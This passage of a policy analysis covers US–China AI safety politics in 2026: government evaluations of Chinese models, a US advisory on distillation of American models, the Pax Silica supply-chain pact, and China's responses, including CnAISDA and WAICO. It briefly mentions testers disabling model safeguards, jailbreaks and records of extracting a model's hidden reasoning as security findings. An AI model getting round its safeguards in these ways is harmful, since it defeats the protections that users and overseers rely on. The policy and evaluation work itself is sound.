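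UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' main safeguards to measure their full ability, so the test did not show how well those safeguards would have worked. UK AISI's earlier tests of safeguards did not name the 22 models involved. A reader in Beijing would see a named Chinese model criticised for weak safeguards while the American model with the weakest safeguards stayed anonymous. The comparison is not quite equal, because UK AISI had to work around the earlier models' safeguards, while the two institutes reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent offensive work at all.

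Moonshot could learn from the published assessment and still had a few days to change the model before releasing the weights. The institutes did not mention contacting the company before publishing. They included a chart from CAISI comparing the best American and Chinese models over time. The *South China Morning Post* in Hong Kong ran its report, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), under the heading "Tech War".

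### The accusation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2.

The accusation concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accepts that the technique has legitimate uses, but describes companies sending millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly hid their locations by using proxy services known as "transfer stations", and bought premium subscriptions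 in bulk for teams of developers to share. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of these campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

Part of the agencies' account of DeepSeek is hard to reconcile with the dates. They wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company drew on American models, including GPT-5, to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The error, if it is one, does not disprove the rest of the accusation, but Chinese officials could cite it as a reason to doubt the whole advisory.

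CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, described the problem mostly as an economic one. He urged companies to guard against campaigns that "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies", according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. Copying also raises a safety concern, because a company that copies a model's skills does not necessarily copy its safeguards.

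The advisory is relevant to closed channels because the agencies wanted the American government, private companies and "allied nations" to share information about distillation. Some of that information would look much like a safety finding. For instance, a record of how someone got a model to reveal its hidden reasoning could help a developer repair a weakness and stop a Chinese competitor. The NSA, a Five Eyes agency that also belonged to the American testing taskforce, would be well placed to pass on such a record. The agencies also referred readers to guidance from NIST, CAISI's parent body, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). But no allied agency signed the advisory, so it is not evidence that Britain or Canada had agreed to share such records.

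The agencies also advised companies to "subtly alter" their answers to users they suspected of distillation. A Chinese official who had read this advice might wonder whether an American safety warning was accurate, although the advice makes commercial sense and does not concern warnings between governments.

### From Pax Silica to the San Francisco Declaration

The San Francisco Declaration, a supply-chain pact, came out of Pax Silica, an initiative that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips, factories and energy behind AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed the founding declaration with representatives of Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea (VOA, 2026). India joined in February 2026, on the last day of its AI summit (Bhandari, *India Signs the Pax Silica*, 2026). After a second summit in June,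 the group had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, by Bean's count in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration at a Pax Silica meeting on 15 November 2026: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Anews. There appears to be no public confirmation that they did.

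The State Department's text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits the signatories to protecting two things. One is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks. The other is sensitive technologies, which include goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, as well as the means of producing them. A technology counts as sensitive in either of two cases:

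- hostile actors who acquired it would gain "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage" or "undue economic leverage" over the signatories;
- its unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to the signatories' economic and national security.

The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. In its accompanying note, the State Department proposed five:

- policies that favour innovation;
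- the use of AI in important sectors;
- cooperation on supply chains;
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply chain security;
- the security and resilience of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

The last of these groups is the most likely to become a channel for safety findings, but neither the declaration nor the note mentions testing models, exchanging results or reporting incidents. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), an article from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months. Sharaf, the Emirati delegate, also discussed "end-to-end security" for AI models with the president of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. That suggests an interest in protecting models from theft and attack, though the group could later take on other work.

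The definition of sensitive technologies might still affect safety findings indirectly. "Knowledge" could include a working jailbreak or a log of a successful cyberattack, since both could give a hostile state an intelligence advantage. A signatory could then cite the declaration as a reason to withhold such a finding from China. This is a possible reading, not an announced policy, and it is strained because a jailbreak is hardly essential to a supply chain.

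The initiative's known projects have little in common with the work of a testing institute. The State Department wanted to put $250 million into minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and to support a cargo-checking system that would begin in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million the government had spent.

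### Who belongs to what

The declaration and the Network each have ten members, six of them the same.

| Membership | Governments |
|---|---|
| Network and declaration | Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| Network only | Canada, European Union, France, Kenya |
| Declaration only | India, Israel, Qatar, United Arab Emirates |

If the European Commission has signed, the overlap rises to seven. The Commission had already joined Pax Silica itself on behalf of the EU in June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Of the Five Eyes countries, only Australia, Britain and the United States signed in San Francisco.

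This overlap is weak evidence of a common purpose. Few countries have both advanced technology industries and close ties with Washington, so any two American-led groups on AI would probably share members. The differences in membership are more informative. Canada, Britain's partner for sensitive AI reporting, is outside Pax Silica, which would be odd if the two arrangements were parts of one plan. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates bring money, energy and shipping to Pax Silica's supply chain but are not members of the Network.

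### The case for an innocent explanation

The declaration does not name China. According to VOA, when the State Department launched Pax Silica, it said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies" and denied that it meant to isolate any one country. A government can look for a second supplier of minerals without meaning to harm the first. In Jervis's terms, that is a defensive step that outsiders can recognise as defensive.

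Other American statements and actions weaken this defence. In a January 2026 speech published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg presented Pax Silica as part of winning "the AI race" against opponents who used dependency "as a leash". On the day of the signing, the Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Tseng reported the signing and the rule together in *The Epoch Times*, a newspaper strongly critical of the Chinese government. Beijing objected to "exclusive groupings" the next day, though the American and Chinese governments were also preparing talks on AI safety.

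The tests of Chinese models are easier to defend because Western companies build on those models. The American coding-tool company Cursor, for example, based one of its own models on a Chinese one. A British institute that ignored GLM-5.2 because it came from China would be failing British users. The institutes also test American models. It is harder to justify including political talking points and market share in a safety test, although a government may have other good reasons to study them.

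### How far an outsider could tell the purposes apart

American officials say that the United States seeks an advantage over China, but a Chinese analyst may still be unsure whether a particular channel serves that aim. When the work is published, the analyst can often find out. The declaration deals with ports, minerals and technology transfer, and it came from an economic official at the State Department. AISI's study of open-weight models has a clear defensive purpose and enough detail for outsiders to judge it. CAISI's reports contain both safety findings and competitive ones, which a careful reader can separate.

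The Network as a whole does not necessarily share Washington's aims. The United States was not listed as a participant in the Network's 2025 exercises, so they are unlikely to have served American competition with China.

Unpublished exchanges are much harder to classify as safety work or competition. Britain and the United States must have shared results on Kimi K3 before publishing them, and they may have withheld the detailed logs, which would be as useful for attack as for defence.

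## What has China said about being left out?

Chinese officials often object to closed groups in AI, but their main remarks on the subject in 2026 were about supply chains, access to models and rivalry with the United States. No official complained in those remarks that the allies had withheld a safety finding. Two Chinese academics wrote more directly about the Network in November 2024, and they cared more about who makes the rules for AI than about who sees the test results.

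### An objection older than the Network

In October 2023, Xi Jinping put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's general statement of how the world should manage AI. It opposed drawing ideological lines and forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. The initiative came weeks before the Bletchley summit and more than a year before the Network launched. Beijing already had other kinds of exclusion to object to, such as US restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China.

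Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, told reporters on 16 November 2026 that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw lines by ideology or form closed and exclusive "small circles". *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, says she presented this as China's consistent view.

The phrase is poor evidence that the Network made China suspicious, because Beijing would probably have used it in 2026 whether or not the Network had alarmed it. The same reasoning applies to b, the chance that a well-meaning group would also stay closed. A new and more specific complaint, such as one about test results that Britain had sent to Canada but not to China, would be much more informative.

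### What prompted each statement

| Date | Speaker | Trigger | Content | Was the trigger the sharing of safety findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | Li Xuan and Li Xing, academics (individual view) | The Seoul agreement to create the Network, and other groups without China | China keeps its distance from Western-led rule-making, but must have a part in setting global norms | Partly: they discuss the Network, but no withheld finding |
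| 5 June 2026 | Mao Ning, foreign ministry (official) | Western media views on US–China rivalry and rival blocs | AI should not belong to the major powers or become a field of confrontation | No |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi Jinping (official) | His own speech at an AI conference in Shanghai | Objects to "overstretching" national security | No |
| 19 August 2026 | Lin Jian, foreign ministry (official) | An American letter telling countries not to join both sides' AI projects | Nobody should force countries to take sides | No |
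| 30 August 2026 | Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster (semi-official) | The approaching US–China talks on AI | Washington must first show that it holds its own companies to the same rules | No |
| 9 September 2026 | Mao Ning (official) | The American accusation that Chinese companies had copied US models | The US should stop making unfounded accusations | No |
| 14 September 2026 | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry (official) | Comments by Anthropic's chief executive on China and chip exports | Exclusive blocs hold back innovation | No |
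| 16 November 2026 | Mao Ning (official) | The San Francisco Declaration on supply chains | Nobody should form closed, exclusive circles | No |

Spokespeople mostly respond to reporters' questions, so the question matters as much as the answer, but news reports can easily leave it out. Zhao (2026), in *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*, gives the question that prompted the June remark. The question also mentioned that Chinese and American companies were cooperating on language models and robotics. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) says only that Mao was "answering a query related to AI". A reader of this shorter report could easily take her words as a protest against a particular group.

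English translations of the same Chinese sentence differ. In Zhao's version, AI should not "slide into competition and confrontation", while in Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026), it should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry". It would therefore be unwise to rely heavily on a single English word.

In the August remark, Lin was defending China's ability to recruit members for its own AI projects, a nearly opposite issue to its exclusion from the Network. A reporter from *The Paper*, a Shanghai news outlet, had asked about an American plan to write to countries that had signed a US "AI Opportunity Statement". An American official had said that these countries could not also belong to China's AI ecosystem. Lin answered that all countries had the right to choose their own partners (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s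 Regular Press Conference on August 19, 2026*), but did not ask for China to join anyone else's projects.

The September remarks were replies to accusations. When American agencies alleged that six Chinese companies had copied American models, Mao said she had not read the reports and that the two countries should cooperate more, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*. Five days later, Guo responded to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had urged Washington to tighten its chip controls. According to the Afghan news agency Khaama Press, Guo argued that exclusive blocs would hinder innovation, particularly in developing countries. Much of that account is paraphrase, so "exclusive blocs" may be the agency's wording rather than his.

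In November, China was responding to a pact on AI supply chains. *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026), from the Hong Kong financial news service etnet, reported Mao's answer alongside the State Department's description of what the signatories wanted to protect. Mao did not mention safety findings.

### What Chinese scholars wrote about the Network

Chinese universities and newspapers have close ties to the state, but their authors do not necessarily speak for it. *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024) appeared in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, about two weeks before the Network launched, with a disclaimer printed under it. Li Xuan works at Zhejiang University of Technology and has advised the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Li Xing is a professor at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies.

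In their article, they explain China's absence from the Seoul agreement as a deliberate choice to keep away from "Global West-centric efforts to set global norms", but conclude that China "must not be excluded" from setting those norms. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a country that stays away by choice has not been excluded. They could answer that they want a different forum, since they praise a Chinese-backed declaration that makes the United Nations the main place to govern AI. If so, an invitation to the Network would not have satisfied them.

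The first claim may also be a way of saving face. Li and Li do not say that anyone invited China or that China declined. Their evidence is that China held its own conference in Shanghai in July 2024 and sponsored a UN resolution that more than 140 countries supported. These actions show that China wanted to lead, but not that it would have refused a place in the Network.

Li and Li describe the competition over AI safety rules as part of a wider rivalry between an established power and a rising one. They know that the Network is for research and testing as well as standards, but they don't suggest that its members will learn of dangers that China won't hear about. They also don't suggest that it is a cover for spying or cyberattacks.

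Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) wrote about the Network's first meeting in the same month, in a friendlier tone than the Chinese scholars who saw the Network as a Western coalition. In the introduction to its preview of the meeting, *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), CISS describes a gathering of officials, executives and academics to promote global cooperation. It expects the meeting to lead AI governance in a new direction and lists the testing of frontier models first among the topics.

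By 2026, some scholars were describing the institutes themselves as instruments of competition. In *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a Fudan University report on trends in AI governance, Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that Britain and the United States had renamed their safety institutes. They interpret this as a move from building guardrails to setting technical standards and guarding against the risks of international competition. That is a fair description of the new mandate of CAISI, the American institute, but they also apply Washington's stated motive to Britain, whose government gave crime and misuse as its reasons.

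The Fudan report also describes a "de-Sinicised" circle of technology partners, meaning one built to do without China. Its examples are chip controls, supply chains and AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. They do not include the exchange of safety findings. The passage appears twice in the published text, with different wording. One version refers to a blockade by allies and a "de-Sinicised" small circle, and the other refers to "management" by allies and an "autonomous" circle. An editor may have softened the paragraph and forgotten to delete the original. If so, the strength of the language in such reports partly reflects what the authors or their editors thought wise to print.

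The same report unintentionally offers an argument for secrecy. It says that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software during its first month of closed testing, and warns that these could cripple critical infrastructure if the technology became public or someone misused it. By that reasoning, even a developer with no hostility to China would restrict the model. But Yao and colleagues do not discuss which governments should see the test results.

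### Experts who talk to Americans

Chinese and American experts have discussed AI risks for years in track-two dialogues, which are meetings between people outside government who often have contacts inside it. CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had held 14 rounds by June 2026. CISS does research for the Chinese foreign ministry and other government departments, so its scholars are a better guide to official thinking than most academics, though they write as individuals.

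Five scholars connected with the project drew on these talks in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays about AI in China and the United States. None of the essays mentions the Network or records a Chinese participant discussing exclusion from it. The talks are therefore evidence of what Chinese experts want from Washington, but only indirect evidence of what they think about the institutes.

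Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, complains that American policy has moved from governing innovation to strategic competition, citing export controls, investment restrictions and technology alliances. She found that Chinese and American experts had very similar worries about AI. Her proposals include discussing evaluations and safety testing, which is close to the Network's own work, but she wants China to do this directly with the United States.

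Qi Haotian, of Peking University, comes closest to asking for safety findings. Writing about military AI, he suggests that the two countries might one day share limited information about testing and the safety of algorithms to reduce the risk of misjudgement. He proposes a two-way exchange and does not claim that China is entitled to what the allies tell each other.

Qi also disputes the usual view that military AI has created an ordinary security dilemma, in which each country only wants to keep what it has. He thinks each hopes the technology will shift the balance in its favour. If he is right, Beijing would still have reasons to compete even if the allies proved that their channel was purely defensive.

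In a later article for the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, which CISS translated, Xiao called continued dialogue a strategic necessity. Xiao (2026) argued in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that talks could not end the competition but could help the two countries manage shared risks and build confidence in technical matters. Xiao was writing in September 2026, when the governments had held no official dialogue on AI since May 2024. Direct talks were an obvious remedy for a Chinese expert to recommend if they worried about missing safety information.

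### Three ways to read the statements

Chinese officials may object to exclusive groups because they are suspicious of them, want to join them, or want other countries to side with China. Their statements should differ somewhat depending on the motive.

| Reading | Audience | Timing | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real suspicion | The states that run the channel, often in private | Soon after the channel starts or does something new | Identifies the channel or the harm that China fears from it |
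| Bargaining for a seat | Washington and its partners | Before talks, summits or decisions on membership | States terms that the other side could accept |
| Appeal to third countries | Governments that could join either side's projects | Around conferences and efforts to recruit members | General principles, along with offers of help |

The best evidence of real suspicion comes from anonymous sources. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Chinese officials were growing anxious that someone could use Anthropic's Mythos models against their country. It reports that they also asked why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. This roughly fits the first reading, since the officials spoke privately and had a particular harm in mind.

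The fear in Bloomberg's account was about an American hacking model and a company's decision to withhold it. Nobody in the account mentions a fear that American agencies are teaching their allies how to use the model, though a government that fears the model might also fear that. The complaint about access was not new. In 2025 Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control from its services, and the foreign ministry said that China opposed turning technology and trade into political weapons. Li Meng's report, *商业炒作!美国一AI模型扬言禁止中企使用*, describes that exchange.

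The timing of the statements in the table is some evidence that China is not suspicious of the safety channels. The Network met in Seoul in July 2026, and Britain and Canada announced in October that they would use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting, but neither event prompted any of the statements. Foreign reporters may not have thought to ask, but Chinese outlets such as *The Paper* and the state broadcaster also ask questions at these briefings, so the ministry could probably have found an occasion to complain. It may equally have decided to keep its worries private.

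Bargaining better explains what China said in late summer. Xi was due in the United States on 24 September, and officials expected to hold talks on AI before then. On 30 August, while those talks were being arranged, Yuyuantantian, an account whose posts often signal official thinking, set out conditions for them. According to Bloomberg, the account demanded proof, before any "substantive" discussion, that American companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also wanted the participants to decide together where a real security threat ends and ordinary technological competition begins.

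The same post accused Washington of trying to make its own "safety boundaries" the default rules for the whole world. The writer thought the Americans were using safety to gain an advantage, and a closed channel could raise a similar suspicion. However, the post was criticizing American rules and companies, and it called for a share in drawing the boundaries.

There is less evidence that China was bargaining for membership in the Network itself. In early 2025, Stanford University's DigiChina project said in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* that the Network had left China out at its outset and that China was positioning its new institute "to take a seat at the table". This is an interpretation by outside analysts, and no Chinese official listed in the table asked for membership. In May 2026, China and the United States agreed to open a dialogue on AI, separate from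 the Network. CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported Guo as saying then that they should work together as "two major AI powers".

Less than three weeks later, Mao told reporters that AI was not the preserve of major powers. This is compatible with Guo's remark, but the two suit different audiences. Guo flattered Washington by treating it as an equal. Mao's remark would please a government in Jakarta or Nairobi that fears the United States and China will divide the technology between them.

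Most of the ministry's language fits this third audience. The June remark led into an invitation to China's July conference in Shanghai. At the conference, Xi objected to the "overstretching" of national security concerns, Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. He also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, and promised 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. Lin called the new AI organisation in Shanghai an answer to "the call of the Global South" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*). His August defence of every country's right to choose its partners was in effect addressed to the countries that would receive the American letter.

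Beijing knew that others interpreted its conference this way. A day earlier, the state broadcaster had asked the foreign ministry about claims that China meant to use the conference to win support from the Global South in a contest between major powers (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*). China could sincerely believe that American-led groups are unfair to it and also see that saying so will win it support.

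The most convincing explanation for the ministry's public remarks is that they were an appeal to third countries, though bargaining explains some of what officials and state media said before the autumn talks. Neither motive rules out suspicion, and bargaining may hide it. When a reporter asked on 16 November whether the San Francisco Declaration would affect the coming meeting between Xi and Trump, Mao repeated the line about small circles and said the two sides were in contact about the meeting. A ministry that was deeply suspicious of the allies but wanted the summit to go ahead might have given the same answer.

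## What have China and other excluded states done in response?

Since the Network launched in November 2024, China has set up a counterpart to the AI safety institutes and a treaty body with 38 founding members, both of which look like responses to the Network. They could be better evidence of exclusion's effects than the foreign ministry's statements about small circles, because setting up an organisation takes more effort than making a statement. But China may have had other reasons for both. To test whether exclusion caused them, it helps to ask what China was already planning, what else it stood to gain, and what it would have done differently as a member of the Network.

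### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared online in early February 2025 and held its launch event days later, alongside the AI summit in Paris. It is a coalition of eight existing institutions. DigiChina lists Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, two Shanghai research institutes, and two state-linked research centres that work on information technology and industry.

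Tsinghua University is central to the association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study based on dozens of interviews, found that the association's telephone number and address both belong to the university. The association's best-known figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xue Lan, who advises the Chinese cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, promoted the association in public. She heads CISS, the Tsinghua centre that holds talks with American experts.

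In mid-2025 the association seemed to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The association did not test models. Its website was only in English and described its job as representing China in dialogue with similar bodies abroad. Fu said it had government support, but it was unclear from which department. Its name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

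### What the association asked for

A document from the Paris launch comes closer to requesting safety findings than any of the Chinese statements from 2026. It proposes making the United Nations the main forum for discussing AI risks, with safety institutes around the world exchanging best practices. It also calls for research bodies, companies and governments to share more information, and for countries to exchange security research and technical tools. The Network's members had made similar plans among themselves three months earlier.

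Singer and colleagues reprint the document in English and Chinese, and the Chinese text is stronger in two places. The English version says the international community should keep "abreast of" the most advanced AI systems, while the Chinese says it should fully understand them. The English proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that could cause a catastrophe, while the Chinese proposes early warnings about the systems themselves. With such warnings, China might have heard about the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced the model. However, the document does not mention the Network and contains no complaint about China being left out.

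### A bid for a seat, or concern about risk?

Much about the association suggests that China wanted a place in international talks. Its organisers launched it abroad and called it China's version of an AI safety institute. It gave foreign officials a single point of contact in Beijing but imposed no new duties on Chinese developers.

The experts behind it were nevertheless worried about AI. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He and Xue had helped write a warning in the journal *Science* that humans could irreversibly lose control of AI systems. Singer and colleagues conclude that these experts feared a catastrophe, but that the government probably backed them mainly to take part in global discussions.

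The lack of testing is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because several member institutions, including BAAI, already tested models, in some cases for dangerous advice about chemicals. The government could therefore have taken the risks seriously without giving the association a laboratory. In July 2024 the Communist Party had also made an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" one of its goals. But the official explanation of that goal mentioned jobs and privacy, so the goal does not show how much the leaders worried about a catastrophe.

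The association was also easy to create. A government with little interest in safety could have put eight existing institutions on one website, so the association was not a costly signal in Kydd's sense. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of how strongly China resented its exclusion.

### Contact with the Network

China was never completely excluded from the Network. According to DigiChina, individual Chinese experts attended some of the San Francisco meetings in November 2024. Two members of the Network had also dealt with Chinese institutions on their own. Singer and colleagues report that the British institute had approached Chinese organisations, and that Singapore had worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

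There seems to be no public record that the association applied to join the Network or that the Network invited it. Members could object that the association tests nothing itself and that its link to the government is vague. They would have little basis for objecting to its structure, because Canada and France also built their institutes from existing organisations. For American officials, any joint project with the association could also conflict with US export law, because BAAI is on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist.

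### Did exclusion lead to the association?

Exclusion from the Network seems to have played only a small part in China's move toward its own institute, because the idea came before the Network existed. Singer and colleagues trace it to November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced their institutes and Chinese experts began to want a counterpart.

The first public sign came at a BAAI conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. Singer and colleagues describe them as responding to a suggestion from Max Tegmark, a US-based AI researcher. Ten countries and the EU had agreed in Seoul a few weeks earlier to build a network without China, and the panellists may also have had that in mind. In September 2024, two months before the Network's launch, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide at the United Nations that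 named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the association's Chinese name.

Exclusion may have delayed the association's founding. Observers quoted by DigiChina wondered whether Chinese officials had held back in 2024 because it would be embarrassing to announce an institute and then receive no invitation. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai were also competing to become the national institute, which could explain the delay.

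The meetings China did attend seem to have influenced it more. At Bletchley, its scientists and officials saw the first institutes announced. After Zhipu signed the safety commitments in Seoul, a Chinese industry alliance drew up a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. If the Network had admitted China in 2024, the Chinese government would still have needed a body to represent it, and the same experts would have been the obvious choice to run it.

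### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's larger project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that will have its headquarters in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. No government had formally announced before then that it would join, as Stan (2026) notes in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. Most of the signatories were African or Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), but Russia, Serbia, Brazil and Cuba also signed.

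Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives Signing the* (2026) records the signings. On 6 November China became the first country to ratify the agreement, and by then there were 38 founding members.

Published summaries of WAICO's work mostly concern spreading and standardising the technology. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a telecommunications body for post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together, and supporting open-source AI. Klerk, a Russian business site, adds exchanges of experience and technology, joint research and education, and the use of AI in industry and medicine.

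| | The Network | CnAISDA | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Launched in San Francisco, November 2024 | Launched in Paris, February 2025 | Agreement signed in Shanghai, July 2026 |
| Members | Nine countries and the EU | Eight Chinese institutions | 38 countries |
| Main work | Testing methods and joint exercises | Representing China abroad and advising its government | Standards, open-source AI and practical cooperation |
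| Sharing of safety findings | Members plan to share them "as appropriate" | Launch document calls for information sharing and early warnings | Neither RCC nor Klerk mentions any |

RCC's summary lists "promoting safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI" among WAICO's aims, and members could share test results as part of exchanging experience. But neither summary mentions joint testing or a duty to report incidents. A country that mainly wanted a substitute for the Network would presumably have put these first.

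Members may also have less need for such a duty if WAICO is built around Chinese open-weight models, because any government with capable testers can download and examine them. That advantage could shrink, because China has been considering limits on foreign access to some of its advanced models, according to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, which summarises a Reuters report.

### Does WAICO overlap with the Network?

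At least nine of the Network's ten members are outside WAICO. No G7 or EU country was among the original signatories, according to *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times. In October 2026, *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, identified Kazakhstan as the only country in both WAICO and Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. Australia, Singapore and South Korea belong to Pax Silica, so they are not in WAICO either.

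Kenya's position is unclear. *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, a report carried by Kenya's state broadcaster, KBC, names China and five other signatories but not Kenya. A Kenyan broadcaster would be unlikely to leave out its own country, so Kenya probably did not sign in July.

China has reportedly tried to recruit at least one member of the Network. In October, Zerkalo, an Azerbaijani outlet, relayed a report from the Brussels publication Rapporteur that China had invited the European Commission to join WAICO. Rapporteur cited unnamed sources who said the Commission had told national experts about the offer. If the report is accurate, China wants WAICO to be open to the states that left China out of the Network, and it may also hope to separate the Europeans from Washington.

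### Would China have founded WAICO anyway?

China proposed WAICO eight months after the Network's launch, so the proposal could be a reaction to it. But WAICO fits a policy that predates the Network. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, justified the project by arguing that AI governance was fragmented and that developing countries had too little say in it. "Fragmented" could refer to groups like the Network, but it would also describe the many national laws and competing sets of principles. China also has a commercial motive, because if dozens of governments adopt standards that suit Chinese models, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell to them.

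These motives would have remained even if the Network had admitted China. The Network's members compare test methods, while China wanted a treaty organisation in Shanghai that would offer training and technology to poorer countries. WAICO is therefore poor evidence that the closed safety channels provoked China. Broader American efforts to restrict Chinese technology, such as the chip controls, are a more likely cause, because they give China a practical reason to look for partners and customers elsewhere.

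### The American letter

WAICO provoked a reaction in Washington. On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 governments that had signed the American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. The draft, which did not name China, warned that membership of Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An unnamed American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways".

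Reuters saw an undated draft of the letter and could not tell when the department would send it. The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". There appears to be no public confirmation that any government received the letter, so it is safer to treat it as evidence of what some American officials wanted than as policy.

Only Kazakhstan faced an immediate choice between Pax Silica, which it joined in late June, and WAICO, whose agreement it signed three weeks later. *Pax Silica или WAICO*, from Радио Азаттык, the Kazakh service of the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe, described the country as reportedly under pressure to decide. RUSI still counted Kazakhstan in both groups in October, two months after the leak.

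Kazakhstan has long tried to stay on good terms with rival powers, and its uranium gives it bargaining power. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and was the origin of 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Expelling it would weaken the supply chain that Pax Silica exists to protect. Kazakhstan was not among the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither were most other Pax Silica members, so its absence is not a sign that Washington punished it.

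The leak may have discouraged governments from joining WAICO. The original signatories and the eight that followed make 37, so at most one of the 38 founding members signed after July. However, the rush of signatures on the last two days of July seems to have been caused by a deadline for becoming a founding member, and the most willing governments had probably signed by then anyway.

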